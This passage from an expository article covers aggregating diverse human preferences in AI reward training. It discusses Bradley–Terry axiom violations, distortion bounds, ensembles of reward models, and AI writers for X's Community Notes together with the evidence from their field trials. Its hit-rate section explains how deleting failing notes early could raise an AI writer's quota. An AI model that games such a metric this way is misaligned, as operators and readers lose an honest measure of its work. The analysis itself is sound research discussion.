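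A simplified version of their counterexample shows how a fit can contradict a unanimous preference. The example has three answers with two features each: $a=(2,1)$, $b=(1,1)$ and $c=(0,0)$. A 60% majority gives the features weights of 1 and 4, so it ranks the answers $a$, $b$, $c$. The other 40% give them weights of −1 and 0, so they rank the answers $c$, $b$, $a$. Every pair splits 60–40, and evenly spaced scores fit that pattern best. The first feature alone already spaces the answers evenly, so the fit gives it a weight of about 0.27 and the second feature a weight of zero.

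Suppose we add $c'$, a near-copy of $c$ with slightly less of the first feature and slightly more of the second, where the increase is half the size of the decrease. The minority prefers $c'$ because it has less of what they dislike. The majority also prefers it, since they value the second feature four times as much as the first. But the fitted reward has a positive weight on the first feature and almost none on the second, so it puts $c$ above $c'$. Correcting the order of two almost identical answers would improve the fit very little and would require weights that fit the other comparisons worse. The full construction also adds near-copies of $a$ and $b$.

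Taking a majority vote on each pair before fitting, as many developers do, restores majority consistency in this setting. But Ge and colleagues prove that every linear rule that uses only which option the majority prefers in each pair violates the Pareto axiom in some cases, because such a rule treats a unanimous preference the same as a 51% majority.

They also constructed a rule that satisfies both axioms. It gives each answer one point for every rival it beats in a majority vote. It then fills the ranking from the top, at each position choosing the highest-scoring answer that a linear reward could place there, and considers only rankings that respect every unanimous preference. They present the rule as a theoretical contribution and do not claim that it trains better models. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) offers a more practical algorithm. On synthetic and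 real preferences, it violated the two axioms less often than linear Bradley–Terry fitting, but did not eliminate the violations.

These theorems do not directly cover a reward model whose whole network is trained, because such a model can change its features to fit the data. But the model still has to generalise from a limited set of comparisons, so it also does not fully match the unrestricted case in which Borda guarantees the Pareto axiom.

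### How much welfare preference training can lose

Violating an axiom may do little harm or a lot. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measured the harm to the average user. They suppose that each person's utility for an answer lies between 0 and 1 and that each person chooses between answers by their own Bradley–Terry model, picking $x$ over $y$ with probability $\sigma(\kappa(u(x)-u(y)))$. The number $\kappa$ (the paper writes it as $\beta$) sets how reliably choices follow utility. With $\kappa=5$, a person chooses the better answer 99% of the time when the utility gap is 1 and 62% of the time when it is 0.1. The distortion of a training method is

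$$\text{distortion} = \max_{\text{populations}} \frac{\text{best achievable average utility}}{\text{average utility of the trained policy}}$$

In the version with a KL limit, both policies must stay within the same distance of the starting model. A distortion of 1 would mean that the method always serves the average user as well as possible.

Some loss is unavoidable if each person gives one comparison. With $\kappa=5$, suppose 20% of users get a utility of 1 from one special answer and nothing from any other, while the other 80% get nothing from the special answer and 0.1 from each of the others. When the special answer is compared with another, the minority almost always chooses it and the majority chooses against it 62% of the time, so the special answer wins almost exactly half of its comparisons. The other answers also tie with each other, so the comparisons don't reveal which answer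 is special, even though its average utility is 0.2 and that of the rest is 0.08. If there are many answers, any method will probably choose one of the others and get 2.5 times less average utility.

Gölz and colleagues prove that, with one comparison per person, every method has a distortion of at least

$$\frac{\kappa}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\kappa}}{1-e^{-\kappa}}$$

when the number of answers is large. One existing method, Nash learning from human feedback, achieves this bound exactly. It does not fit a reward. It looks for a policy that no other permitted policy would beat in more than half of head-to-head comparisons.

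Standard RLHF does worse. Without a KL limit, its distortion is at least about $\kappa$ when $\kappa$ is large, which is roughly twice the minimum, and at most the square of the formula above. With a KL limit, the distortion can grow exponentially in $\kappa$. The proof uses a popular answer $c$ that appears in nearly all the comparisons but is almost never written by the starting model. The reward model learns about two other answers, $a$ and $b$, mainly from their comparisons with $c$. A tiny minority loves $b$, so $b$ does slightly better against $c$ than $a$ does, although the average person gets far more from $a$. The KL limit keeps the policy from moving to $c$, so it chooses $b$ over $a$.

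Such a mismatch could arise when developers reuse comparisons of another model's answers. Gölz and colleagues leave open whether the exponential loss can occur when the compared answers come from the starting model itself. These figures are all worst cases over every possible population, so they do not predict the loss in a typical one. Because distortion measures average utility, a method could have a distortion of 1 and still ignore a small group completely.

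### Several reward models that vote

If a single reward model hides disagreement, developers could train several. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) proposes a small set of weighted reward models whose rankings split in the same proportions as the population's preferences. If 70% of annotators prefer A to B, then reward models with 70% of the total weight should score A above B. The calibration error is the squared difference between these two shares, averaged over prompts and pairs of answers. Two reward models are enough for the three example notes. One has a weight of 0.7 and ranks the notes as the left does, and the other has a weight of 0.3 and ranks them as the right does.

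The method needs only the split of votes on each pair, not a record of who gave which label. Halpern and colleagues prove that the number of reward models needed for an average error of $\varepsilon$ grows in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$, however many annotators there are. They also prove that developers can drop reward models that represent extreme views with only a limited loss of accuracy. Finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally intractable in general, so they build the set one model at a time, training each new model on the errors that remain and then adjusting all the weights.

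They tested this on four datasets, three with human labels and one with scores from other models, using sets of up to eight reward models built on Meta's Llama 3 8B. Two to four reward models were usually enough to match the division of votes better than any single model that always sides with the majority could, and the gains tapered off at around six. This comparison somewhat favours the method, because an ordinary Bradley–Terry model also outputs a probability for each pair. A well-fitted one could predict a 70–30 split by itself, though the policy trained on it would still follow the majority.

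Matching every pair does not guarantee that the set represents the population. Suppose all three pairs among A, B and C split 50–50. If half of the people rank them A, B, C and the other half C, B, A, nobody puts B first. If people are spread evenly over all six possible rankings, a third of them put B first. Pairwise votes can't distinguish these populations, and Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that capturing people's top choices would require more than pairwise judgements.

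A developer can train a separate policy on each reward model, then show users several answers, let them pick a policy, choose a policy at random with probability proportional to its weight, or merge the answers into one. This works well for a chatbot that gives advice, but a developer who needs a single public statement still has to choose an aggregation rule.

### Choosing one statement for a group

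Researchers on two Google DeepMind projects had to make that choice. Bakker and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, asked people to write short opinions on moral and political questions, such as whether to raise taxes on the rich. A language model with 70 billion parameters drafted candidate consensus statements, and the participants rated them. The researchers used the ratings to train a reward model that predicts, from a person's written opinion, how much that person will like a given statement. For a new group, the system drafted several statements, predicted every member's rating of each, combined the predictions with a welfare function and selected the highest-scoring statement. The researchers considered welfare functions ranging from the plain average to rules that favour the least satisfied member.

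In more than 70% of comparisons, participants preferred the selected statements to those of a language model only prompted for the task. They also preferred them to the best human-written opinion in more than 65% of comparisons. The system also beat a fine-tuned model without the final selection step, which is the most direct evidence that predicting and combining individual ratings helped. When the researchers secretly left out some members' opinions in another test, those members were more likely to disagree with the resulting statement, so the system was not just writing bland text that anyone would accept.

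Tessler, Bakker and colleagues turned this into a longer procedure, the Habermas Machine, in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). Members of a small group write their opinions, and the system drafts candidate statements. A reward model predicts how each member would rank the statements, and a voting rule called the Schulze method combines the predicted rankings to choose a winner. The members then criticise the winning statement, and the system uses their criticisms to draft and select a revised version.

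Across experiments with 5,734 participants, people preferred the machine's statement to a human mediator's 56% of the time. This preference is modest, and the mediators were other participants, not trained professionals. People also rated the machine's statements as clearer, more informative and less biased, and the groups' views tended to converge after the discussion. The main findings held in an online citizens' assembly with a demographically representative sample of the UK population.

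The Schulze method selects the option that beats every other option in a head-to-head majority vote, if one exists. Among the three example notes, it would select A, which the entire right rejects. Any protection for minorities therefore has to come mostly from the drafting and the round of criticism. Tessler and colleagues' analysis of the texts suggests that the successful statements included dissenting views while respecting the majority's, but if a group had a fixed majority and poor drafts, the voting rule would not protect its minority.

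Both systems resemble a writer of community notes that predicts how its drafts will be rated and submits the best one, except that the questions in these studies were mostly about values and policy. Finding a statement that the group endorses is a reasonable goal when the group is deciding what it wants, but it is not enough on a factual question, because neither selection rule can detect an error that all the members share.

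### Whether to combine preferences at all

Some researchers think most of this work solves the wrong problem. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that a combined reward serves an average user who does not exist. If 60% of people like direct answers and 40% like careful qualifications, a model can give each person what they want without a voting rule. She claims that this would benefit users with minority tastes without making anyone else worse off, and cites gains of 15–30% for personalised models over ordinary ones on a benchmark of personalised tasks.

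*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) quantifies the gain from tailoring a policy to each user's group. Suppose half of users get a utility of 1 from answer X and 0 from answer Y, and the other half get the reverse. Any shared policy, even one that mixes X and Y at random, gives an average utility of 0.5. A policy that chooses the answer based on the user's group can give everyone 1. The paper introduces a training method that uses one comparison per person and matches the best possible distortion bound for every listed group at once, even when the groups overlap.

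The method also did well on real ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. The researchers simulated one comparison per person from the ratings and measured the distortion for each of six overlapping groups, defined by characteristics such as age, gender and coffee expertise. Distortion for the worst-served group averaged 1.08 with the method, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning with one policy for everyone. Serving the four coffees at random scored 1.12, better than either of the shared policies the researchers trained, because training for the whole population had made several groups worse off. Coffee is a favourable case for personalisation, though, because people can drink different coffees without affecting each other.

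A note under a public post is different, since it is useful partly because everyone sees the same one. If left-wing and right-wing readers each received the correction they preferred, each side might not know what the other had read, and neither could point to the note in an argument. Gârbacea largely accepts this limit on personalisation. She proposes "bounded personalization", in which tone, length and level of detail adapt to the user, while factual accuracy, the handling of misinformation and the protection of other people from harm stay the same for everyone. She also warns that unrestricted personalisation could trap people in filter bubbles and make them easier to manipulate.

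People disagree about where the boundary between the two lists lies. Opposing camps often dispute whether a sentence on immigration or vaccines is factual information or a matter of emphasis. Gârbacea suggests settling such boundaries through open deliberation that people can contest, but that process would also need a rule for combining the views of people who disagree.

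## Training a reward model and a note writer on community ratings

Li and colleagues proposed using the bridging score as the reward for a note-writing language model, but real raters are too slow to supply that reward directly. A successful note on X takes about a day to reach Helpful status, while reinforcement learning may need scores for many thousands of drafts. RLCF therefore trains a reward model to predict the ratings.

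### From predicted ratings to a reward

In the proposed training loop, the policy reads a post and drafts a note. The reward model predicts how different types of raters would rate the draft, and the software calculates the intercept those ratings would produce. The training algorithm then makes the policy more likely to write drafts with a high expected intercept.

Li and colleagues leave most of the details open, but they cite the rating predictor in *Supernotes* (De, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) as a model to follow. All four of its authors also worked on the RLCF proposal. Supernotes simulates a jury of real Community Notes raters. It keeps each juror's generosity $i_u$ and factor $f_u$ at the values that X's algorithm estimated from their past ratings, so only the new note's intercept and factor are unknown. It finds them by least squares:

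$$(\hat i_n, \hat f_n) = \arg\min_{i,\,f} \sum_{u \in J} \big(\hat r_{un} - \mu - i_u - i - f_u f\big)^2$$

Here $J$ is the jury and $\hat r_{un}$ is the rating the model predicts from juror $u$.

For example, suppose a jury has three members with a factor of −0.8 and one with +0.8, and that $\mu = 0.17$ and $i_u = 0.1$ for everyone. If the model predicts ratings of 0.9 from the three and 0.3 from the fourth, the draft's mean rating is 0.75. The fitted line passes through 0.6 halfway between the two sides, and subtracting 0.27 for $\mu$ and generosity leaves an intercept of 0.33. If the model predicts a rating of 0.7 from everyone for a second draft, its mean is lower, at 0.70, but its intercept is 0.43, which is above X's threshold of 0.4. Training on the intercept would therefore favour the second draft, whereas the first would score higher if the model were trained on the mean.

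A simpler design would train a model to predict the final score directly. Li and colleagues argue only briefly against this, saying that RLCF should use the varied judgements of the whole community. Predicting individual raters also has practical advantages. A note with 71 ratings provides 71 training examples instead of one. Its final score also depends on who happened to rate it and how many did, so a model trained on final scores would learn some of that noise. With simulated raters, the developer can choose whose ratings to predict, see which raters would rate a draft poorly, and change the aggregation rule without retraining the predictor. However, averaging over many simulated raters does not remove an error that the predictor makes about all of them.

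Li and colleagues expect that a policy trained only on the predicted intercept would quickly settle on safe, bland notes. They suggest also rewarding notes that are new in style or that take a different approach to framing or research, using human-written notes as examples to learn from. They give no formula, but a simple version would be

$$R(x,y) = \hat i_n(x,y) + \lambda\, v(x,y)$$

where $v$ measures how much the draft differs from earlier notes and $\lambda$ sets how much that matters. Suppose a safe draft has an intercept of 0.45 and a novelty of 0.1, while an unusual one has 0.38 and 0.6. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the unusual draft wins by 0.50 to 0.47, even though it would miss the threshold for publication. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the safe draft wins. Novelty can help the policy discover better ways to explain a correction, but a strange or misleading note can be novel too.

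Li and colleagues also suggest letting raters explain their judgements in free text, because ratings contain little information about how to improve a note. If a rater commented that a statistic was outdated, for example, a language model could use the comment to revise the note at once, and developers could use it in later training.

### How Supernotes predicts a jury

Supernotes combines several proposed notes into one that a divided audience might accept. De and colleagues built it because roughly nine in ten posts with a proposed note never have a note reach Helpful status. Some proposed notes are one-sided, and sometimes several notes each contain only part of the useful context.

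The system prompts OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini with the post, a selection of its existing notes and the tags that raters attached to them, such as "Sources not included or unreliable". It produces 100 candidate notes for each post by varying the selection and order of the existing notes.

The reward model estimates the probabilities that a given rater would rate a candidate note Helpful, Somewhat Helpful or Not Helpful. It uses a ten-layer neural network that takes 1,026 numbers as input. An embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, supplies 512 for the post and 512 for the note. The other two are the rater's factor and intercept.

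De and colleagues trained and tested the model on 2.1 million public ratings of English-language notes from 2023 onwards. They sorted the ratings by date, using the first 80% for training, the next 10% for tuning and the last 10% for testing. They kept each note within one period and estimated the raters' factors without using later ratings, so the test resembles predicting the future. The model reached an AUC of 0.85, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation.

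To score a candidate, the system picks jurors at random from everyone in the Community Notes data and draws one rating for each juror from that juror's predicted probabilities. De and colleagues found that drawing ratings at random, instead of always choosing the most likely one, cut the average error in the predicted note score from 0.16 to 0.09. Always choosing the most likely rating can exaggerate agreement. If every juror had a 55% chance of choosing Helpful, for example, that method would record a unanimous vote for the note.

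A jury chosen this way reproduces the existing mix of raters, but De and colleagues mention other options, such as a more polarised jury for sensitive political posts. However the jury is chosen, the system represents each juror only by a factor and an intercept. Two people with the same values get identical predictions for every note, even if one is a doctor and the note concerns vaccines. The simulated jury is therefore much less diverse than a real one.

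Before scoring, the system discards candidates that fail basic fact-checking rules. A language model checks for biased wording and for speculation or opinion. Simple software rules check that links work and already appear in the existing notes, and that the text, excluding links, is no more than 280 characters. Broken or invented links were the most common problem, affecting 8% of candidates. The filters don't check whether a linked page supports the claim, and De and colleagues list that check as future work. Of the candidates that pass, the one with the highest predicted intercept becomes the Supernote.

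### How well the predicted jury chose

De and colleagues first tested the simulated jury on 2,000 notes from the test period. Its top choice for a post was also the note with the highest score from real ratings 70% of the time, almost twice the rate of random guessing. Accuracy was 76% on posts with two notes, 73% with three and 49% with more. The system's actual task is harder in one respect, because it has to choose among 100 machine-written candidates, but a wrong choice matters less when many of them are nearly as good.

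They then recruited 42 American adults, split evenly between left and right, and showed each of them 12 posts from a pool of 100. Under each post, participants saw the Supernote and the best existing note without knowing which was which. They chose the Supernote 75.2% of the time. On the scale from 0 to 1, Supernotes had an average rating of 0.76 and the existing notes 0.58. Participants also rated the Supernotes higher for sources, clarity, coverage, context and neutral language.

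The selection of posts favoured Supernotes. De and colleagues included only posts where no existing note had reached Helpful status and where their model scored the Supernote above both the best existing note and the 0.4 threshold. The result therefore covers only cases where the system is confident and does not measure how often it can improve on human notes in general. Participants judged helpfulness, and the study did not separately check whether the Supernotes were accurate.

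When De and colleagues applied the Community Notes formula to the participants' ratings, Supernotes scored 0.32 on average and the existing notes 0.24. The Supernotes were therefore more acceptable across viewpoints, but their average was below the 0.4 that the model had predicted for each. The formula's penalty may explain some of the shortfall, because it pulls the scores of notes with few ratings towards zero, and only about five people rated each note. Choosing the highest of 100 predictions may also have contributed, because it favours candidates that the model overrates.

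A follow-up experiment separated the effect of the jury from the effect of the language model. Twenty participants compared Supernotes with randomly chosen candidates for the same posts and preferred the Supernotes 61.5% of the time. When both texts drew on the same existing notes, the figure was 59.1%, with a confidence interval that extended down to 50%. The predicted jury seems to improve the choice of candidate, but much of the advantage over human notes probably comes from using a language model to combine them.

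Supernotes is a form of best-of-n, with $n = 100$. It never changes GPT-4o-mini's weights, so the model doesn't improve from one post to the next. To turn Supernotes into RLCF, a developer would use the jury's score to update the note writer's weights.

### Published training runs

As of October 2026, no published training run appears to use a predicted bridging score as its reward. Li and colleagues proposed a research agenda but reported no experiments. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) trained a policy partly on users' "Love" reactions, but that signal pools everyone's clicks.

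Tong and colleagues trained both a reward model and a policy in work published under the name RLCF. From 2.1 million scientific papers, they built about 720,000 pairs matched by field and date, with one paper in each pair cited much more than the other. They trained a small language model, Scientific Judge, to reason about each pair and pick the more cited paper, rewarding it with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Its accuracy on new pairs rose from 58.1% to 77.3%.

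They then used the judge to train a larger model to propose research ideas. For each starting paper, the policy wrote a group of $G$ ideas, and the judge compared every idea with every other. The reward for idea $i$ was its share of wins:

$$r_i = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} s(i,j)$$

where $s(i,j)$ is 1 if the judge prefers idea $i$ and 0 otherwise. Training then raised the probability of ideas that won more often than the others in their group.

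A panel of three other language models preferred the trained policy's ideas to the untrained policy's in 81.5% of cases. When Tong and colleagues repeated the training with a judge that had not learned from citations, the figure was still 73.0%, so the citation data accounts for only a small part of the gain. Nobody carried out the proposed research, and Tong and colleagues acknowledge that the panel's verdicts may not reflect real impact. The experiment shows that developers can train a policy on a community signal with ordinary reinforcement learning. It does not test a bridging reward, because a paper can collect all its citations from one camp.

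### X's Community Writer

X has gone furthest in using community ratings to produce notes. In September 2025 it opened a public interface through which anyone can run an AI note writer, while human raters still decide which notes everyone sees. The largest user of this public interface is X's own Community Writer. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes the system as it operated in June 2026, when it produced 52% of the notes that reached Helpful status. Miller, Baxter and their colleagues work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, and three of them also worked on the RLCF proposal.

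Posts enter the interface's feeds when X users request a note or show doubt in other ways, for example by asking X's chatbot Grok whether a post is true. The Community Writer chooses which posts to work on, drafts notes, filters them and tracks the early ratings of the notes it submits. Community ratings influence most of these steps.

| Component | What it does | What it takes from community ratings |
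|---|---|---|
| Notable Post Model | Predicts which posts will get a Helpful note | Training on whether earlier posts got one |
| CN Grok | Researches and drafts notes | Special post-training on Community Notes data |
| Grok 4.20 | Researches and drafts notes from a longer prompt | No special training described |
| ClaimOpinion | Scores whether a draft addresses the post's claims without adding opinion | Training on raters' tags and notes' status |
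| Helpfulness Rejector | Blocks drafts unlikely to reach Helpful status | Special post-training on Community Notes data |
| Recent Context Rejector | Blocks drafts that repeat recent mistakes | Examples of recent successes and failures in its prompt |
| Screenshot Rejector | Compares a note's sources with the post's images or video | No training on ratings described |
| Revision Rejector | Blocks second attempts that add too little | No training on ratings described |
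| Deletion Model | Withdraws submitted notes that are likely to fail | Training on early ratings and notes' status |

The Notable Post Model is a small neural network. Its inputs include a post's text, its views and reposts, and how earlier notes on the same author's posts fared. In the largest feed, it passed only 17.1% of posts. This filtering made the system miss more posts that deserved attention, and the feed's coverage of human-written Helpful notes fell from 73.4% to 55.8%.

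For each remaining post, CN Grok and Grok 4.20 can search the web and X, and each writes up to three drafts. Either model can decline if the post needs no note or if the model finds no good source. CN Grok works from a short prompt that includes sources X users have suggested, while Grok 4.20 gets detailed instructions on what makes a good note. ClaimOpinion picks the best draft from each writer. If both drafts pass the later filters, the system submits CN Grok's, and on a random 10% of posts it may submit Grok 4.20's as well.

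ClaimOpinion is a fine-tuned version of DistilRoBERTa, a small language model from 2019. X also uses it to decide which AI writers may join. A new writer submits practice notes, and X looks at the latest 50. At least 30% must score above the 20th percentile of Helpful notes, and no more than 30% may score below the 5th percentile. At least 95% must have working links, and at least 98% must pass a check for abuse. These tests exclude careless writers, but a well-phrased false note with a working link could pass them all.

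The Helpfulness Rejector is a customised Grok model that can research a draft before predicting whether it will succeed. The system samples its judgement five times and sets a stricter threshold for posts with less demand for a note. The Recent Context Rejector needs no training of its own, because its prompt contains the latest 100 Helpful notes and the latest 100 that raters turned down or the writer deleted because of their ratings. The Screenshot Rejector comes closest to an independent check on accuracy. For example, if a note says a video shows an older event, the source must contain the same footage.

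With these filters, the system submitted notes on 1.3% of the posts in the largest feed over four weeks (8,981 of 682,889). The writers had drafted notes for 76,787.

Li and colleagues proposed predicting individual raters' ratings and then combining the predictions. None of the components whose training Miller and colleagues explain works this way. They mostly learn from notes' final status, so the bridging algorithm affects them through the labels it assigned to earlier notes. Training on final status is simpler, and it targets the outcome the operators want, which depends partly on whether a post is visible enough to attract raters. But such a filter is not trained to distinguish an inaccurate note from an accurate one that one camp would reject, since neither reaches Helpful status.

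The Deletion Model does use raters' viewpoints. Once a note has three ratings, the system checks it every minute. The interface sorts the ratings and tags into three groups, for raters with negative, neutral and positive factors, and a logistic regression predicts the note's outcome from the counts. Three Helpful ratings from one side can therefore produce a different prediction than three spread across both sides. With only three or four ratings, the system deletes a note only if the model's confidence is very high. Miller and colleagues trained the model on snapshots of older notes taken as they collected their first 30 ratings, so that it would learn from the kind of incomplete evidence available in use.

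### Hit rate and quota

X also rewards AI writers for good ratings by letting them submit more notes. Their quota depends on their hit rate:

$$\text{hit rate} = \frac{\text{Helpful} - \text{Not Helpful}}{\text{all notes counted}}$$

The rate's numerator counts notes by their final status. Its denominator also includes notes that still need more ratings. The 14-day version of the rate leaves out any of these with fewer than ten ratings, so that writers aren't penalised for choosing posts that few people see. X uses the higher of this 14-day rate and the rate over the last 100 notes.

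A writer with a hit rate of 5% can submit 15 notes a day. The limit rises to 50 at 10%, 200 at 15% and to the maximum of 500 at 20%. X slows writers that try to expand too quickly, and cuts the limit to five notes a day if three of a writer's last five notes with a final verdict were Not Helpful. Human writers average 10.4% Helpful and 9.0% Not Helpful on comparable notes, which gives a hit rate of 1.4%. An AI writer with that record would get about five notes a day.

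The quota doesn't change any model's weights, but it gives the people who run a writer a strong reason to predict ratings accurately. It can also discourage useful notes. Suppose a writer has a hit rate of 15% and is considering a note with a 12% chance of reaching Helpful status and no chance of being rated Not Helpful. Publishing such notes could only help readers, but it would lower the writer's hit rate and reduce its quota. A note on a contested claim with a 30% chance of each verdict would lower the expected hit rate even more, because its expected contribution to the numerator is zero.

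Early deletion can raise the quota too. Suppose a writer has submitted 100 notes, of which 20 are Helpful, 5 are Not Helpful and 75 need more ratings. Its hit rate is 15%. According to Miller and colleagues, notes deleted before they receive a verdict still count in the total, but not as failures. If the writer had deleted the five Not Helpful notes in time, its hit rate would be 20% and its limit could rise from 200 notes a day to 500. Deletion also spares volunteers from rating weak notes, which is the reason Miller and colleagues give for it.

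### What X has not disclosed about CN Grok

CN Grok is the part of the system closest to a policy trained on community feedback. Miller and colleagues say that its post-training used Community Notes data to improve its research, judgement and presentation, and drew on what people had previously found helpful. They do not name the training algorithm or the reward, or call the method RLCF. The appendices cover only the quota rules and how many ratings notes receive. X's released software includes the writers' prompts and the training code for the Notable Post Model and the Deletion Model, but Miller and colleagues mention no such release for CN Grok's training.

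Several methods would fit their description. X could have trained CN Grok to imitate notes that reached Helpful status, or to prefer successful notes over failed ones. It could also have used reinforcement learning, with something like the Helpfulness Rejector supplying the reward. The choice matters because imitation keeps a model fairly close to notes that people have written and rated, whereas reinforcement learning can push it towards anything the reward model scores highly, including notes unlike any that raters have seen.

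The system's results cannot show how much the training helped, because CN Grok's notes also benefit from the choice of posts, the filters and the deletions. It could be fairer to compare the two models on the random 10% of posts where Grok 4.20 may submit a parallel note, though their prompts also differ. Miller and colleagues do not report results for the two writers separately.

Outside researchers may struggle to fill the gap. Li and colleagues describe the open Community Notes data as a testbed for new training methods, but Miller and colleagues note that X prohibits developers from using its interface or content to train or fine-tune a foundation or frontier model. An independent team could still study small rating predictors like the one in Supernotes, but it might need X's permission to train a large note writer with them.

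## Field evidence on acceptance across political groups and on trust

The most detailed public test of whether people in opposing camps approve of AI notes used an AI writer that was not trained on community ratings. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026), who had both also worked on the RLCF proposal, ran this writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. It published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts, which they compared with 1,332 notes that people had written on about half of the same posts. They had 108,169 ratings from 42,521 Community Notes raters, who could see which notes came from an AI.

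The note writer was a chain of prompts to commercial models. Grok-4-fast searched the web and X for evidence, and GPT-5-mini decided whether the post needed a note and, if so, wrote it. It wrote no note for 29.0% of posts because they seemed unlikely to mislead anyone, and for another 6.9% because evidence was lacking. The prompts specified sources from the left, centre and right, and notes that people with different viewpoints would approve. The aim of bridging therefore came from the prompts, and only the final filter, X's ClaimOpinion classifier, was trained on ratings.

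The trial can therefore show that AI notes can win approval across groups, but not that RLCF would produce that approval. If anything, a good result would make the case for RLCF harder to make, because a model trained with RLCF would have to beat an ordinary model with a careful prompt.

### Late notes get fewer ratings

The AI notes did worse on X's own measure, with 13.07% reaching Helpful status compared with 18.02% of the human notes. But X offered a post to AI writers only after enough users had flagged it, whereas people could write a note as soon as they saw the post. On posts that had both kinds, 66.0% of the human notes came first. The median AI note received 22 ratings and the median human note 51. X's algorithm pulls the scores of notes with few ratings towards zero, so a good note that arrives late can fail because too few people rate it.

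Li and Bakker tried several ways of making the comparison fairer.

| Notes compared | AI notes reaching Helpful status | Human notes reaching Helpful status |
|---|---|---|
| All notes | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| Notes with at least 10 ratings | 18.7% | 20.9% |
| Notes with at least 30 ratings | 27.9% | 27.0% |
| AI and human notes written within 60 minutes of each other | 21.6% | 22.8% |
| Notes rescored using only people who rated every note on the post | 2.4% | 1.9% |

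Only the first two gaps are statistically significant. The 30-rating rule is a rough correction because it discards 58% of the AI notes and 36% of the human ones, and the notes that attract many ratings are not a random sample. Matching by time is cleaner but leaves only 405 notes. AI and human notes seem to reach Helpful status about equally often once their exposure is similar.

The last row comes from Li and Bakker's common-rater analysis, which ran X's scoring algorithm on only the 13,721 ratings from people who had rated every note on a given post. AI notes had an average helpfulness score of 0.21, and human notes 0.18. After adjusting for differences between posts, the estimated advantage for AI notes was 0.019, which is unlikely to be due to chance. Very few notes of either kind passed the threshold, because each had only about eight ratings left.

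This analysis controls for who did the rating, but it can't control for reading order because the data do not show which note a rater saw first. Someone who has already learned from a human note that a video is old may find a second note on the same point less useful, or more convincing.

Direct comparisons suggest a small advantage for AI notes. Li and Bakker found 21,978 cases in which one person had rated both an AI note and a human note on the same post. The person gave both the same rating in 71.0% of cases, rated the AI note higher in 15.8% and rated the human note higher in 13.2%. When every post counts equally, the AI note received the higher score from X in only 46.4% of pairs, though the timing handicap still affects those scores.

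### Which raters preferred the AI notes

Li and Bakker also modelled individual ratings, which avoids the thresholds and let them compare political groups. They sorted raters by rater factor, which in X's data is negative for people who rate like the left and positive for people who rate like the right.

| Rater group | AI notes: average share of Helpful ratings | Human notes: average share of Helpful ratings | AI advantage in the grouped model |
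|---|---|---|---|
| Left (factor below −0.15) | 79.6% | 68.1% | 0.095 |
| Neutral | 89.6% | 76.8% | 0.098 |
| Right (factor above +0.15) | 73.1% | 67.5% | 0.012 |

The final column is on the 0-to-1 rating scale and comes from a model that allows for differences in rater generosity and note quality. In that model, left-leaning and neutral raters score AI notes almost 0.1 points higher than human notes, while right-leaning raters score the two nearly the same.

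The right-leaning group's 5.6-point gain in the plain percentages looks better than the model's result. The percentages weight every note equally, whereas the model uses individual ratings, so notes with more ratings have more influence on how it compares the groups. Both results could be correct if right-leaning raters liked the AI notes mostly on posts that attracted little attention.

The main version of the model replaces the three groups with a curve. For a rater with factor $f$, the estimated advantage of an AI note over a human one is

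$$\Delta(f) = 0.104 - 0.087f - 0.190f^2$$

The formula gives an advantage over the human notes of 0.00 at $f=-1$, 0.10 at $f=-0.5$, 0.104 at the centre, 0.01 at $f=+0.5$ and −0.17 at $f=+1$. The advantage peaks at about 0.11 slightly left of centre, and the human notes do better beyond about $f=+0.55$.

The figure for +1, which would mean that strongly right-leaning raters clearly prefer human notes, deserves little weight. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) treats any rater whose factor is beyond 0.5 in either direction as ideologically extreme, so a factor of 1 is far from the centre. A curve with one bend, fitted mainly to people nearer the middle, can easily be wrong there. The grouped model is a safer guide because it doesn't depend on that curve. In that model, the gain lies mostly with moderate and left-leaning raters, and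 the average right-leaning rater is close to indifferent.

Li and Bakker describe their result as more positive ratings across the political spectrum, which is true of the percentages. But the bridging score can rise even when nearly all of the improvement comes from one camp. Suppose an AI note raises the left's average rating by 0.095 and the right's by 0.012. The note's intercept, midway between the two camps, rises by about 0.05, and the fitted line tilts further towards the left.

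The centre estimate was fairly robust when Li and Bakker changed the model. It was 0.096 on posts that had both kinds of note and 0.105 after they adjusted for how long a note had been up. It fell to 0.066 when they adjusted for differences between posts instead of between notes. In an exploratory breakdown by topic, the advantage was 0.170 for health posts and 0.113 for politics and elections, but only 0.031 for posts about AI-generated content, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

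### What raters praised and what they rejected

The tags raters attached to their ratings give some idea of where the AI notes' advantage comes from. On posts with both kinds of note, raters praised the sources in 58.2% of favourable ratings of AI notes, compared with 51.2% for human notes. In less favourable ratings, they called AI notes argumentative or biased 15.4% of the time, compared with 22.3% for human notes. The AI notes cited Reuters almost five times as often as the human notes, which more often linked to other posts on X. Part of the political gap might arise because left-leaning raters respond better to news outlets like Reuters, but Li and Bakker did not test this.

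Raters did not find the AI notes more accurate than the human notes. They chose the tag "Incorrect" in 24.0% of their less favourable ratings of AI notes and 22.6% of those of human notes, a difference that could be due to chance. These tags record only the errors that raters noticed.

The AI writer's clearest weakness was deciding when to write a note. In 36.6% of the less favourable ratings of AI notes, raters said the note was not needed, compared with 25.7% for human notes. The AI writer sometimes treated jokes, satire and personal opinions as factual claims. It also missed posts that deserved a note. Of the posts it skipped for lack of evidence, 12.2% later received a human note that reached Helpful status. A reward based on how raters judge finished notes might not teach the AI writer when to write nothing.

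### AI writers across the whole platform

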